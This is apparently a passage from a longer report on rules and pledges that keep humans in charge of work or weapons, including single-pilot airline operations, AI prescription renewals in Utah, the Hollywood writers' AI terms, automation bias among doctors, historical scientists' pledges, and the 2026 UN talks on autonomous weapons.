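Airline pilots in Europe have so far kept their rule, an EU legal requirement for two pilots at the controls of commercial airliners. Aircraft manufacturers proposed that on long flights one pilot could fly the cruise alone while the other slept, and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, began work with the stated aim of allowing this safely. It required the new arrangement to be as safe as the existing one.

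Pilots' unions campaigned against it on both sides of the Atlantic. The European Cockpit Association argued that airlines would use the longer rest periods to extend duty hours, and that flights with only one pilot throughout would come next. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists both safety and job security among the unions' concerns.

In June 2025 the agency published research by a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The report found that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits (quoted in AIN, 2025). The problems included a lone pilot falling ill or drowsy, and having no colleague to catch mistakes (afm.aero, *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*, 2025). Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), four specialists in aviation medicine and health, raised similar concerns in a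 medical journal. The agency paused its plans until cockpits can monitor a pilot's workload and health and take over safely in an emergency.

Safety evidence explains the pause better than union opposition does. The pause did follow strong union opposition, according to a trade report by afm.aero (2025), but the unions had objected for years while the work went ahead, and the agency stopped when its own study came back negative. Union pressure may still have made the agency more careful. If a future cockpit passed the safety test, the unions would probably still object, and the agency's decision would show which explanation is better.

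The burden of proof probably helped the pilots more than their campaign did. Anyone who wanted to remove a pilot had to show first that the flight would be equally safe, so missing evidence favoured the existing rule. Utah waived its rule first and is collecting much of the evidence during the trial. Doctronic's main evidence beforehand was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner. The state's best defence is that a doctor approved each renewal in the meantime.

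### The Hollywood writers' contract

Anyone may write a film without a licence. The Writers Guild of America won its protections against AI through a 148-day strike in 2023. Under the resulting contract, studios can't treat AI output as literary material or use it to reduce a writer's credit, on which later payments depend. When studios give writers material that came from AI, they must say so, and they can't require writers to use AI.

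The contract doesn't ban studios from generating scripts, but it removes much of the money they would save by generating a rough draft and hiring a writer to fix it. This may be more durable than a ban because studios have less to gain from evading it. The guild can take a violation to arbitration, whereas the DeepMind staff seeking a union would still have to persuade Google to bargain over military work.

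A negotiated rule binds only the companies that sign the contract. A producer that hasn't signed can release an AI-written series online, and if audiences like it, the signatories will want looser terms. They can ask for them each time the contract expires. The 2023 agreement expired on May 1, 2026, so writers had to defend its AI terms in negotiations less than three years after striking for them.

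### When approval becomes a formality

A rule requiring a human decision can stay in force even if the human stops making the decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A fairly simple program checked diagnoses against a list of approved tests, and the doctors signed off on its rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the account. California's law makes this practice harder to defend because it requires a reviewer to consider the patient's circumstances, but it sets no minimum time per case.

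More time helps only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the machine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The trial was small and nobody's health was at stake, but many of these doctors followed the wrong advice even though they knew that AI makes mistakes.

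Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to disagree with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In 1,443 examinations done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% after. The study was not randomized, so a heavier workload or a change in patients might explain part of the drop. If using AI does erode skill, a doctor's approval becomes a weaker safeguard the longer the doctor works with it.

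These findings make Doctronic's 91% agreement rate hard to interpret. Doctors might agree because the AI is usually right or because agreeing is easy. A test that planted a few dangerous recommendations among the real ones and counted how many the reviewers caught would distinguish the two explanations. The need for such a test will grow if the company succeeds, because its co-founder Adam Oskowitz hopes AI will let doctors manage thousands more patients.

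### Income, access and accountability

Professions profit from the rules they defend. Doctors can charge a fee for each prescription renewal that requires them, and airlines must pay two pilots on each flight that requires two. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients to come in, which lets them check for other problems. Doctors are also paid for these appointments.

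This protection can seriously harm patients who can't get to a doctor. Doctronic says that all but five of Utah's counties have areas that are short of primary-care doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate mental health care. Nolla charges from $4.99 a month and promises a treatment plan in about 15 minutes. Someone who runs out of blood-pressure tablets and can't get an appointment may be in more danger than someone whose renewal came from software. Doctronic also argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so the careful reassessment that the licensing board describes may be better than what many patients get. If so, requiring a doctor could mean that patients still pay the doctor's fee but get very little of the doctor's judgment.

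Doctors reply that someone has to answer for mistakes. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that medicine depends on judgment and accountability as well as on reaching an answer. A doctor who prescribes recklessly can lose their career, a penalty that doesn't apply to software. Doctronic's original terms of service disclaimed liability for its system, which made this objection very strong. The company says it has since taken out malpractice insurance for its AI, but Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace that the courts haven't settled whether such a company bears the same responsibility as a doctor.

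Accountability is a good reason to require that someone with money and a licence at stake stand behind each prescription, but a weaker reason to require that a doctor approve each one. A company that had to pay for every injury, and that the state could shut down, might take at least as much care as a tired doctor working through a queue of renewals. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania who is open to AI prescribing, thinks the systems should first have to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. If states adopted and enforced such standards, doctors would have to justify their role in approving prescriptions by showing that they catch errors the software misses.

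## What became of earlier pledges outside AI?

The AI pledges are less than ten years old, and many of the people and companies behind them are still deciding what to do. Some older pledges in physics, biology, arms manufacturing and sex education have had decades to succeed or fail.

### The physicists who refused Star Wars money

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. The programme soon offered universities research grants. In the summer of 1985, four physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge, which Thomsen (2018) reprints in full in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that no system could reliably protect the population and that trying to build one would speed up the arms race.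 They also thought that anyone who took the money would lend the programme their university's good name, so the pledge ruled out harmless SDI research as well as work on weapons.

By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The activist magazine Science for the People later put the American total above 7,000, including 57% of the faculty at the 20 highest-rated physics departments. In Britain, 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments that organisers approached signed a similar pledge, Physics Today reported. The 2018 weapons pledge drew a much smaller share of AI researchers.

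The pledge carried no penalties, and the only threats came from its opponents. Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's head of research, said that professors were free to criticise defence policy and that he was "also free not to give money". The Pentagon later described this as his personal view, according to *A Shield in Space* (Lakoff and York, 1989).

SDI's Defense Department budget still rose from $1.0 billion in 1984 to $3.2 billion in 1987, according to *Statement of Robert F. Hale* (Hale, 1987). Researchers at 81 campuses took part, but universities received only 2.7% of the contract money in the first three years, while private contractors received almost three quarters. Even if every university in the country had refused, SDI would have lost very little of its contract funding. James Ionson, who ran the grants office, wasn't worried about quality either, and said that "two second-rate scientists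 are as good as one first-rate one".

The signers also hoped to persuade Congress, and may have had some success. Congress gave SDI $3.5 billion for 1987 instead of the $5.35 billion Reagan wanted (Physics Today), and $3.9 billion for 1988 instead of $5.8 billion. Time's *Star Wars Hollow Promise* attributed much of the disbelief in Congress to technical doubts. The pledge helped publicise those doubts, but so did a critical study by the American Physical Society and a letter from more than 2,000 scientists at government and industrial laboratories. The general in charge of SDI said in 1986 that the signature drive was "having a lot of impact", but an SDI spokesman claimed a year later that there had been none.

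The pledge had no visible effect on whether the research went ahead. It may have helped slow the budget's growth, though nobody can say by how much. In 1993 the Clinton administration replaced the SDI office with one that focused on shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, which probably mattered far more than the pledge did.

Some opponents of SDI thought the pledge was wrong in principle. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, shared the signers' worries about the programme but urged "extreme caution" about pressuring colleagues to refuse its money. Academic freedom protects researchers who accept a grant as much as those who turn one down. Charles, in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, describes an electrical engineer at Cornell, one of the places where the pledge began, who used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals. The pledge would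 have stopped that work because of who paid for it, even if the results were useful to everyone.

### Why signers' good behaviour proves so little

Many of the people who signed the SDI pledge were not the ones SDI most needed. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by September 1985, but the pledge had gained less support among the engineers. Physics Today reported that between a fifth and a quarter of Cornell's electrical engineering faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Lakoff and York suspect that many of the physicists who signed got their funding from civilian agencies and knew little about defence research. Scientists at weapons and industrial laboratories typically couldn't choose who funded their work. For some of them, signing would have meant promising to resign, so they wrote to Congress instead.

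The signatures could be misleading. In a random telephone poll of 549 American physicists, respondents called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which paid for the poll, opposed SDI and so had no reason to exaggerate support for the research.

The selection problem is that people who sign a pledge often already intend to do what it asks, so their later conduct makes the pledge look more effective than it was. In a hypothetical department of 100 scientists, 60 oppose a weapons programme, though three of them would still take its money. The other 40 don't mind the programme, and 20 of them would take the money. All 60 opponents sign a pledge to refuse it, and nobody changes their plans. A year later, 95% of the signers have refused the money, compared with 50% of the others. The pledge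 seems to have raised the refusal rate by 45 percentage points, although it had no effect.

The gap between signers and non-signers has two parts:

*observed gap = effect of signing + difference that existed before anyone signed*

To measure the effect of signing a pledge, researchers need to know what the signers would have done if they hadn't signed. They can estimate this by finding non-signers who closely resembled the signers beforehand. Nobody seems to have done this for the SDI pledge, but researchers have done it for American teenagers who promised not to have sex.

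### Teenagers who promised to wait

In 1993 the Southern Baptist church began a movement in which young people publicly promised to abstain from sex until marriage. Within a few years, about one in eight American adolescents had made this promise. Nobody could formally enforce the promise, but many pledgers' parents, friends and congregations knew about it.

In *Promising the Future*, Bearman and Brückner (2001) studied virginity pledges using a large national survey that began following students in grades 7 to 12 in the mid-1990s. On average, pledgers first had sex about 18 months later than other students. After adjusting for religiosity and other differences, the researchers estimated that pledging reduced the chance of first having sex in any given period by about a third. But pledgers who broke the promise were less likely than other students to use contraception the first time.

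The effect also depended on how many schoolmates had pledged. The promise delayed sex only in schools where some students had made it, and the delay disappeared once pledgers exceeded roughly 30% of the school. Bearman and Brückner argue that pledging gave teenagers a distinctive identity, supported by a group of like-minded friends, and that it stopped being distinctive when a large part of the school joined.

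The ten engineers in the earlier example, and probably rival companies, behave in the opposite way, because each finds it easier to comply as more of the others do. A personal pledge may be more like the teenagers' promise if people sign it mainly to show what sort of person they are, in which case each signature could mean less as more people sign.

Later research cast doubt on the delay itself. Rosenbaum (2009), in *Patient Teenagers?*, used the same survey but chose the comparison group much more carefully. Of the students over 15 who in 1995 had neither had sex nor pledged, 289 had pledged by the following year. Rosenbaum compared them with 645 who hadn't pledged but had resembled them before the pledge on more than a hundred characteristics, including religious belief and attitudes to sex and birth control.

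Five years after pledging, the two groups did not differ in how many had had sex before marriage, how old they were the first time, or how many had sexually transmitted diseases. The pledgers were less likely to use condoms or other birth control. Since 82% of them denied ever having pledged, whether because they had forgotten or because they wouldn't admit it, the pledge can't have been doing much to restrain them.

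*Virginity Pledges Among the Willing* (Martino et al., 2008) reports a somewhat more favourable result from a different survey. It estimates that 34% of pledgers had sex within three years, and that 42% of them would have done so without the pledge. Both studies could be right if pledging delays sex for some teenagers and the effect fades after a few years, but they also used different samples and methods. Matching can't account for differences the survey didn't measure, so if pledgers were already more determined to wait, the estimated eight-point effect would be too high. At best, the pledge only delayed sex, and it may have had no effect.

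### Companies that gave up landmines

The landmine campaigners chose their signers better than the physicists did, because they went to the manufacturers. Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) named 47 American companies that had helped to make antipersonnel mines, their parts or their delivery systems. The organisation had asked each company to renounce any future involvement in making these mines. Motorola was the first to agree, in June 1996, and 17 companies had agreed by the time the report appeared (Human Rights Watch). The number eventually rose to 19, or 40% of the 47.

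These promises had some informal enforcement behind them. In its letter, Human Rights Watch told each company that a coalition of more than a hundred groups would publicise the company's name and call on its shareholders to act. A company like Motorola, which sold telephones to the public, had much more to fear from this than a specialist arms maker did.

Companies gave up almost nothing by keeping the promise, however. American stockpiles were full, as Multinational Monitor pointed out in 1998, and apparently nobody in the United States was making the mines. According to Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines*, the country had produced none since 1996, although no law prevented it. Even so, 27 companies were still refusing to make the promise when Human Rights Watch wrote to them again in 2000. One was Alliant, whose Accudyne plant had assembled the mines' "brains". *Meet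 the People Who Make Land Mines* reported that Alliant would not promise to stay out of the business, even though the plant said it had already stopped making antipersonnel mines. Alliant evidently wanted to be free to accept a future order, which suggests the promise could have mattered if the Pentagon had placed one. The Pentagon placed no order, so the companies' pledge made no visible difference.

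The American campaign was part of an international movement whose main success was the Mine Ban Treaty, which states signed in Ottawa in December 1997. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. The company promises contributed little to it. The United States, their main customer, proposed five amendments that would have weakened the treaty, and stayed out after the other countries rejected them, according to the Institute for Policy Studies. In the countries that joined, the treaty removed the domestic customer, which no manufacturer's promise could do, so even a company willing to make mines had nobody at home to sell to.

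The treaty held among most of its members for more than 25 years. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, and by February 2026 all five were out. Their withdrawals complied with the treaty, which lets a country leave on six months' notice unless it is at war. Ukraine, which was at war, instead announced that it was suspending its obligations, a step the treaty doesn't provide for.

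The five governments argued that Russia, which never joined the treaty, was using mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and that they could not safely give up a weapon their likely attacker would use. Opponents of the withdrawals replied that mines go on killing civilians for decades after a war, and that a humanitarian rule is worth little if countries drop it as soon as they feel threatened. Both sides have a point, but the threat can't be the whole explanation, because Norway also borders Russia and chose to stay. The treaty postponed the return of landmines in the five countries that left, and it still holds among the roughly 160 that remain.

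### A pause that scientists meant to end

The most successful of these pledges was also the shortest. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a germ that resisted antibiotics or caused cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, promising to put off two types of experiment and asking scientists everywhere to do the same. One type would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists understood the dangers better or found ways to contain them.

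Only eleven people signed, but they included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of their leaders knew one another, so a breach would have been hard to hide and embarrassing. No breach of the pause is known.

In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Researchers could do low-risk experiments in ordinary laboratories, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. A few experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines, which bound everyone who received its grants. For example, Martin Cline, a doctor in California, lost grants and gave up the chairmanship of his department after he treated two patients abroad with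 recombinant DNA in 1980 without his university's approval.

The NIH guidelines did not cover companies that took no federal money. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that applied to every laboratory in the city, including those without federal funding. The NIH relaxed its rules as time passed without the feared accidents.

James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it and thought the scientists had frightened the public over a danger that didn't exist. Defenders of the pause reply that nobody could have known this in 1974, and that waiting a few months did little harm compared with what a serious accident might have done. The pledge held for as long as its signers intended, but it would have been much harder to keep for ten years while rivals got rich from the forbidden experiments.

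### The gene-edited babies

The organisers at Asilomar mostly confined the discussion to laboratory safety and left aside the ethics of altering human genes. That question became urgent around 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for editing DNA. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the change on to later generations.

In 2015 several groups of scientists called for researchers to hold back on heritable human gene editing. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until there was good evidence of safety and a broad social consensus in favour. They had no way to enforce this, and nobody was responsible for deciding when society had reached a consensus. Each scientist was left to judge whether the conditions had been met, whereas in 1976 the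 NIH could tell biologists exactly which recombinant DNA experiments they could resume.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed in 2019. He had not signed the calls for restraint and had decided that he could go ahead. Several American scientists knew something of his plans and advised him against them, but none raised a public alarm. One person with a laboratory and willing patients could defeat the purpose of the calls, even if every other scientist kept to them.

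Scientists almost unanimously condemned He Jiankui for implanting edited embryos. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and convicted two colleagues. China's rules already forbade what he had done but carried no specific criminal penalty. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

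*Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, 2019) asked governments to commit to a ban for a fixed period, after which each country would decide for itself. Governments have not done this collectively, but many have their own laws. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) found policies on the subject in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, although five of them allowed exceptions. Many of the laws were older than CRISPR, so they did not result from the calls of 2015.

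The scientists' appeal therefore failed at its first serious test. The legal bans have done better, as nobody has publicly confirmed another such birth since 2018. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, and promised not to use the technique unless research showed it was safe. The bans may soon face more pressure, because investors who have spent that much will eventually want a country that allows the technique.

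### What the lasting commitments had in common

| Commitment | Who joined | Who could punish a breach | Cost of keeping it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Leaders of a very small field | Colleagues, then the main funder | A few months' delay | Held until official rules replaced it |
| Refusal of SDI money, 1985 | 57% of faculty at the top 20 physics departments | Nobody | Small for physicists with other grants | No visible difference to the research |
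| Abstinence pledge, from 1993 | About one US adolescent in eight | Family, friends and church | Grew as the signers got older | Short delay at best |
| Landmine renunciation, 1996–97 | 19 of 47 companies | Campaigners and shareholders | Almost nothing while there were no orders | No visible difference |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Most of the world's states | Other states, mainly through diplomacy | Rose sharply for Russia's neighbours after 2022 | Held for most, postponed for five |
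| Calls against editing embryos, 2015 | Prominent scientists, but not He | Nobody, then the Chinese courts | Giving up a chance to be first | Broken within three years; legal bans have held since |

Most of the leading physicists signed the Strategic Defense Initiative pledge, but it had little effect on the research because contractors did most of the work. Eleven biologists achieved more with their call for a pause because almost everyone who could have broken it worked in their small field. For a pledge about AI, the number of signatures is therefore less informative than what share of the people able to do the forbidden work have signed.

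Replacing a promise with an official rule also seems to have helped. Biologists had to keep their voluntary pause for less than a year before Asilomar, and the NIH could soon withhold money from anyone who ignored its guidelines. After 2018, a Chinese scientist who wanted to copy He Jiankui risked prison. But a binding rule that lets members withdraw still depends on their wanting to stay. Five countries left the landmine treaty when they came to fear an invasion.

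These comparisons can't establish that any of these features caused a pledge to last, because the cases are so few and differ in so many ways that almost any theory would fit them. The recombinant DNA pause was short, required little sacrifice, and involved a small, well-connected group, and any one of those features might explain its success. The SDI pledge also faced a determined president, while the biologists had no such opponent.

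The cases are also famous, which is why records of them survive. Scientists and companies have surely made many promises that nobody broke or wrote about, and a promise that prevented something would leave little trace. A fairer test would be to list every pledge made in several fields in, say, 1985, including the forgotten ones, and trace what became of each.

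## Have campaigns and pledges produced binding international rules on autonomous weapons?

After governments failed to agree on a landmine ban in the UN's usual forum for restricting weapons, those that wanted a ban negotiated a treaty elsewhere. Opponents of autonomous weapons have been working through the same UN forum since 2014. By December 2026, this work had produced no treaty, only an agreement among governments to spend two more years on a text that might not be binding.

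### From open letters to formal talks

The forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it restricts. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and CCW members held their first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. The researchers' first open letter appeared in July 2015, so it can't have started the talks, though it may have helped keep them going. Members set up a formal expert group in December 2016. The roboticists who wrote to the UN in 2017 addressed their letter to the convention's members.

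In 2023 members told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair drafted a text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries said the text was a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the group then agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons.

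The clearest written evidence of the scientists' influence is a European Parliament resolution of September 2018, which called for a ban and cited the 2015 and 2017 letters and the 2018 pledge. But the Parliament controls no armed forces, and the EU is only an observer at the CCW.

In late 2017, AI researchers in Australia, Belgium and Canada each wrote to their own government asking it to back a ban on autonomous weapons, and the outcomes can be roughly compared. Belgium's parliament passed a resolution supporting a ban the next year, and Belgium was among the countries that pushed hardest for a treaty in 2026. In Canada, the prime minister instructed the foreign minister in 2019 to advance international efforts towards a ban. Australia continued to oppose one. Belgium had been the first country to ban landmines and cluster bombs, so its politicians may have needed little persuading. All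 three governments were hearing from other campaigners at the same time, and Belgium and Canada might have moved towards supporting a ban without the letters.

### Four years of votes

Large majorities in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, have backed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The counts given here are from its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. The 2023 resolution passed by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). The vote was 161 to 3 in 2024, with 13 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024), and 156 to 5 in 2025, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). In 2026, the number in favour rose to 163 (Stop Killer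 Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

Support for the resolutions has been very broad but has not grown. Governments can vote yes without accepting limits on any weapon, because the resolutions only express concern and arrange further talks. The United States neither opposed the resolutions nor abstained in 2023 or 2024, but by 2026 it was resisting binding rules.

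Russia and Belarus voted no in both of those years. India, Mali and Niger joined them in 2023, Computer Weekly reported, and North Korea did in 2024. The countries that abstained in 2024 included China, Israel, Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states, and four of those have since left the landmine treaty because of Russia. A government that expects to need a weapon soon tends to be wary of banning it, even when it is not a great power.

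### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from November 16 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for doing so. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 are members of the convention, they make up 77% of its membership, more than the 86 states a two-thirds rule would have required.

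Other counts of the treaty's supporters range from 50 to 130 because they measure different things. Fifty states signed a statement in October asking for a strict negotiating mandate. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the campaign's figure of 130, which covers all countries, including those outside the CCW.

Governments arrived with very different proposals, several of which The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) describes.

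| Who proposed it | What they proposed | Time allowed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate a treaty | One year | Binding |
| The conference chair, a Swiss ambassador | Negotiate a protocol | Two years | Binding |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiate an instrument | Not reported | Left open |
| United States | Hold talks on an agreement | Five years | Non-binding |
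| Final agreement | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Until 2028 | Left open |

Russia, which had announced no position beforehand, held up the meeting on the first day by objecting to the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what followed in detail, from the campaigners' side. By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the treaty's supporters began to compromise, accepting first a protocol that would mostly codify existing law, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts.

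Under the text as it stood at about two in the morning on Saturday, members were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and its chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Both terms were gone by 3:30, and delegates announced the deal an hour later.

The choice of verb matters less than it seems, because the UN's binding 2024 cybercrime convention came from a mandate, proposed by Russia, to "elaborate" a convention. But that mandate specified a convention from the start, while the Geneva text specifies only "an instrument". Even if delegates agree on every paragraph by 2028, Russia or the United States can still refuse to make it binding. Still, members have moved from formulating elements of an instrument under the 2023 mandate to drafting the instrument itself.

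The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed this as a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be viewed less favourably. Max Tegmark, whose institute organised the 2018 pledge, complained that states had agreed merely to talk "for the 14th year", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

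Under the consensus rule, one government can stop a new norm from becoming law even when every other government wants it, much as one engineer's departure in the earlier example could bring down a norm that everyone else wanted to keep. The government doesn't have to persuade anyone, because it can keep withholding its consent. Scientists who win over a ninety-ninth government therefore change very little in the Geneva negotiations unless they also persuade Russia and the United States.

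### Why some governments oppose a treaty

The United States, Russia and Israel say that existing humanitarian law is enough. That law requires armies to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions before attacking. These duties apply to every weapon, including future ones. An army that releases a drone unable to tell a soldier from a farmer already breaks the law.

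The Red Cross replies that the law doesn't deal well enough with the particular risks of these weapons. Its legal adviser, Georgia Hinds, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that commanders remain responsible for making sure an attack is lawful. They therefore have to know roughly what the weapon will hit, and when. If software selects the target and the time of the strike hours after launch, the commander can't meaningfully weigh the harm to civilians. Existing law sets no minimum for how much a person must know or decide, but a treaty could set one.

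A second dispute is about definitions. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning only weapons with several features at once, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would prohibit almost nothing. A very broad ban could cover the guns that protect ships from missiles. Edwards reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has suggested a ban between these two, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and any whose effects humans can't adequately understand, predict or control. That could still allow a gun that shoots only at missiles. The text agreed in September makes it harder to claim that the subject of the talks is unclear, although states can accept a definition and still disagree about what to ban.

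Opponents also doubt that rivals would comply. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and an army could switch between them with a software update. A country that kept its word might then face an enemy that hadn't. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and states have largely respected it, but those lasers offered armies little that they couldn't get in other ways. Autonomy is much more tempting because a drone that can choose its own target remains useful when an enemy jams the radio link that a piloted drone depends on.

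The humanitarian case against a ban, which the United States made in a 2018 paper to the CCW, is that machines might kill fewer civilians. Software doesn't panic, seek revenge or shoot first out of fear, and a machine can wait and look again because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. Campaigners answer that these systems can behave unpredictably and that a faulty program could repeat the same mistake across thousands of drones. Armies could settle part of this disagreement by publishing how often autonomous and human-approved strikes hit the wrong people in comparable conditions. Such data would not fully settle it for Hinds, who calls letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions a moral line and says it is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

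### What American rules require

The United States prefers national controls and has set out its own in the 2023 Defense Department directive. The directive sets a loose standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires realistic testing and a legal review. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces use them.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including systems that defend a base or a crewed ship under human supervision. The deputy secretary can waive the review for other weapons if there is an urgent military need. All these approvals cover a type of weapon, not a particular strike. The Pentagon has since set up a working group on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian.

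### What armies already do

Most of the drones used in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars have a human pilot, but news reports often treat armed drones and autonomous weapons as the same thing. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), for example, describes autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", spreading in those wars. NPR reports that people remain in control of the drones in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, though sometimes from very far away. The UN attributes 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones, so much of the current killing would fall outside a ban on autonomous weapons.

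There is far more evidence of software that helps people choose targets. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Palantir's Maven system had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the Iran war. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many officers were presumably working at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

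In a 2024 investigation, +972 Magazine reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name before authorising a strike. The Israeli military disputed this and described the system as a database that analysts use alongside other sources. Even by the magazine's account, a person approved each attack, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon under the 2018 pledge or most treaty proposals.

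Some drones used in Ukraine come close to being autonomous weapons. A pilot still chooses the target, such as a tank, but software then steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming would otherwise cut the connection.

There is much less evidence of weapons choosing targets by themselves. A UN panel reported in 2021 that systems including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which could attack without a link to an operator, had attacked retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The panel didn't establish that the drone had attacked without such a link on that occasion, or that it had killed anyone. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute points to media reports of early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Activists told the Associated Press that armies had used such drones in a few places, but that widespread use hadn't begun.

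Governments can still ban autonomous weapons before most armies depend on them, as they did with blinding lasers. They probably have much less time left than they have already spent talking, because drones and software that recognises targets already exist and are cheap to combine.

### Leaders who say humans must stay in control

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in the same month as the Geneva conference. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to a December column by Catherine Thorbecke, China said in its account of the talks that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

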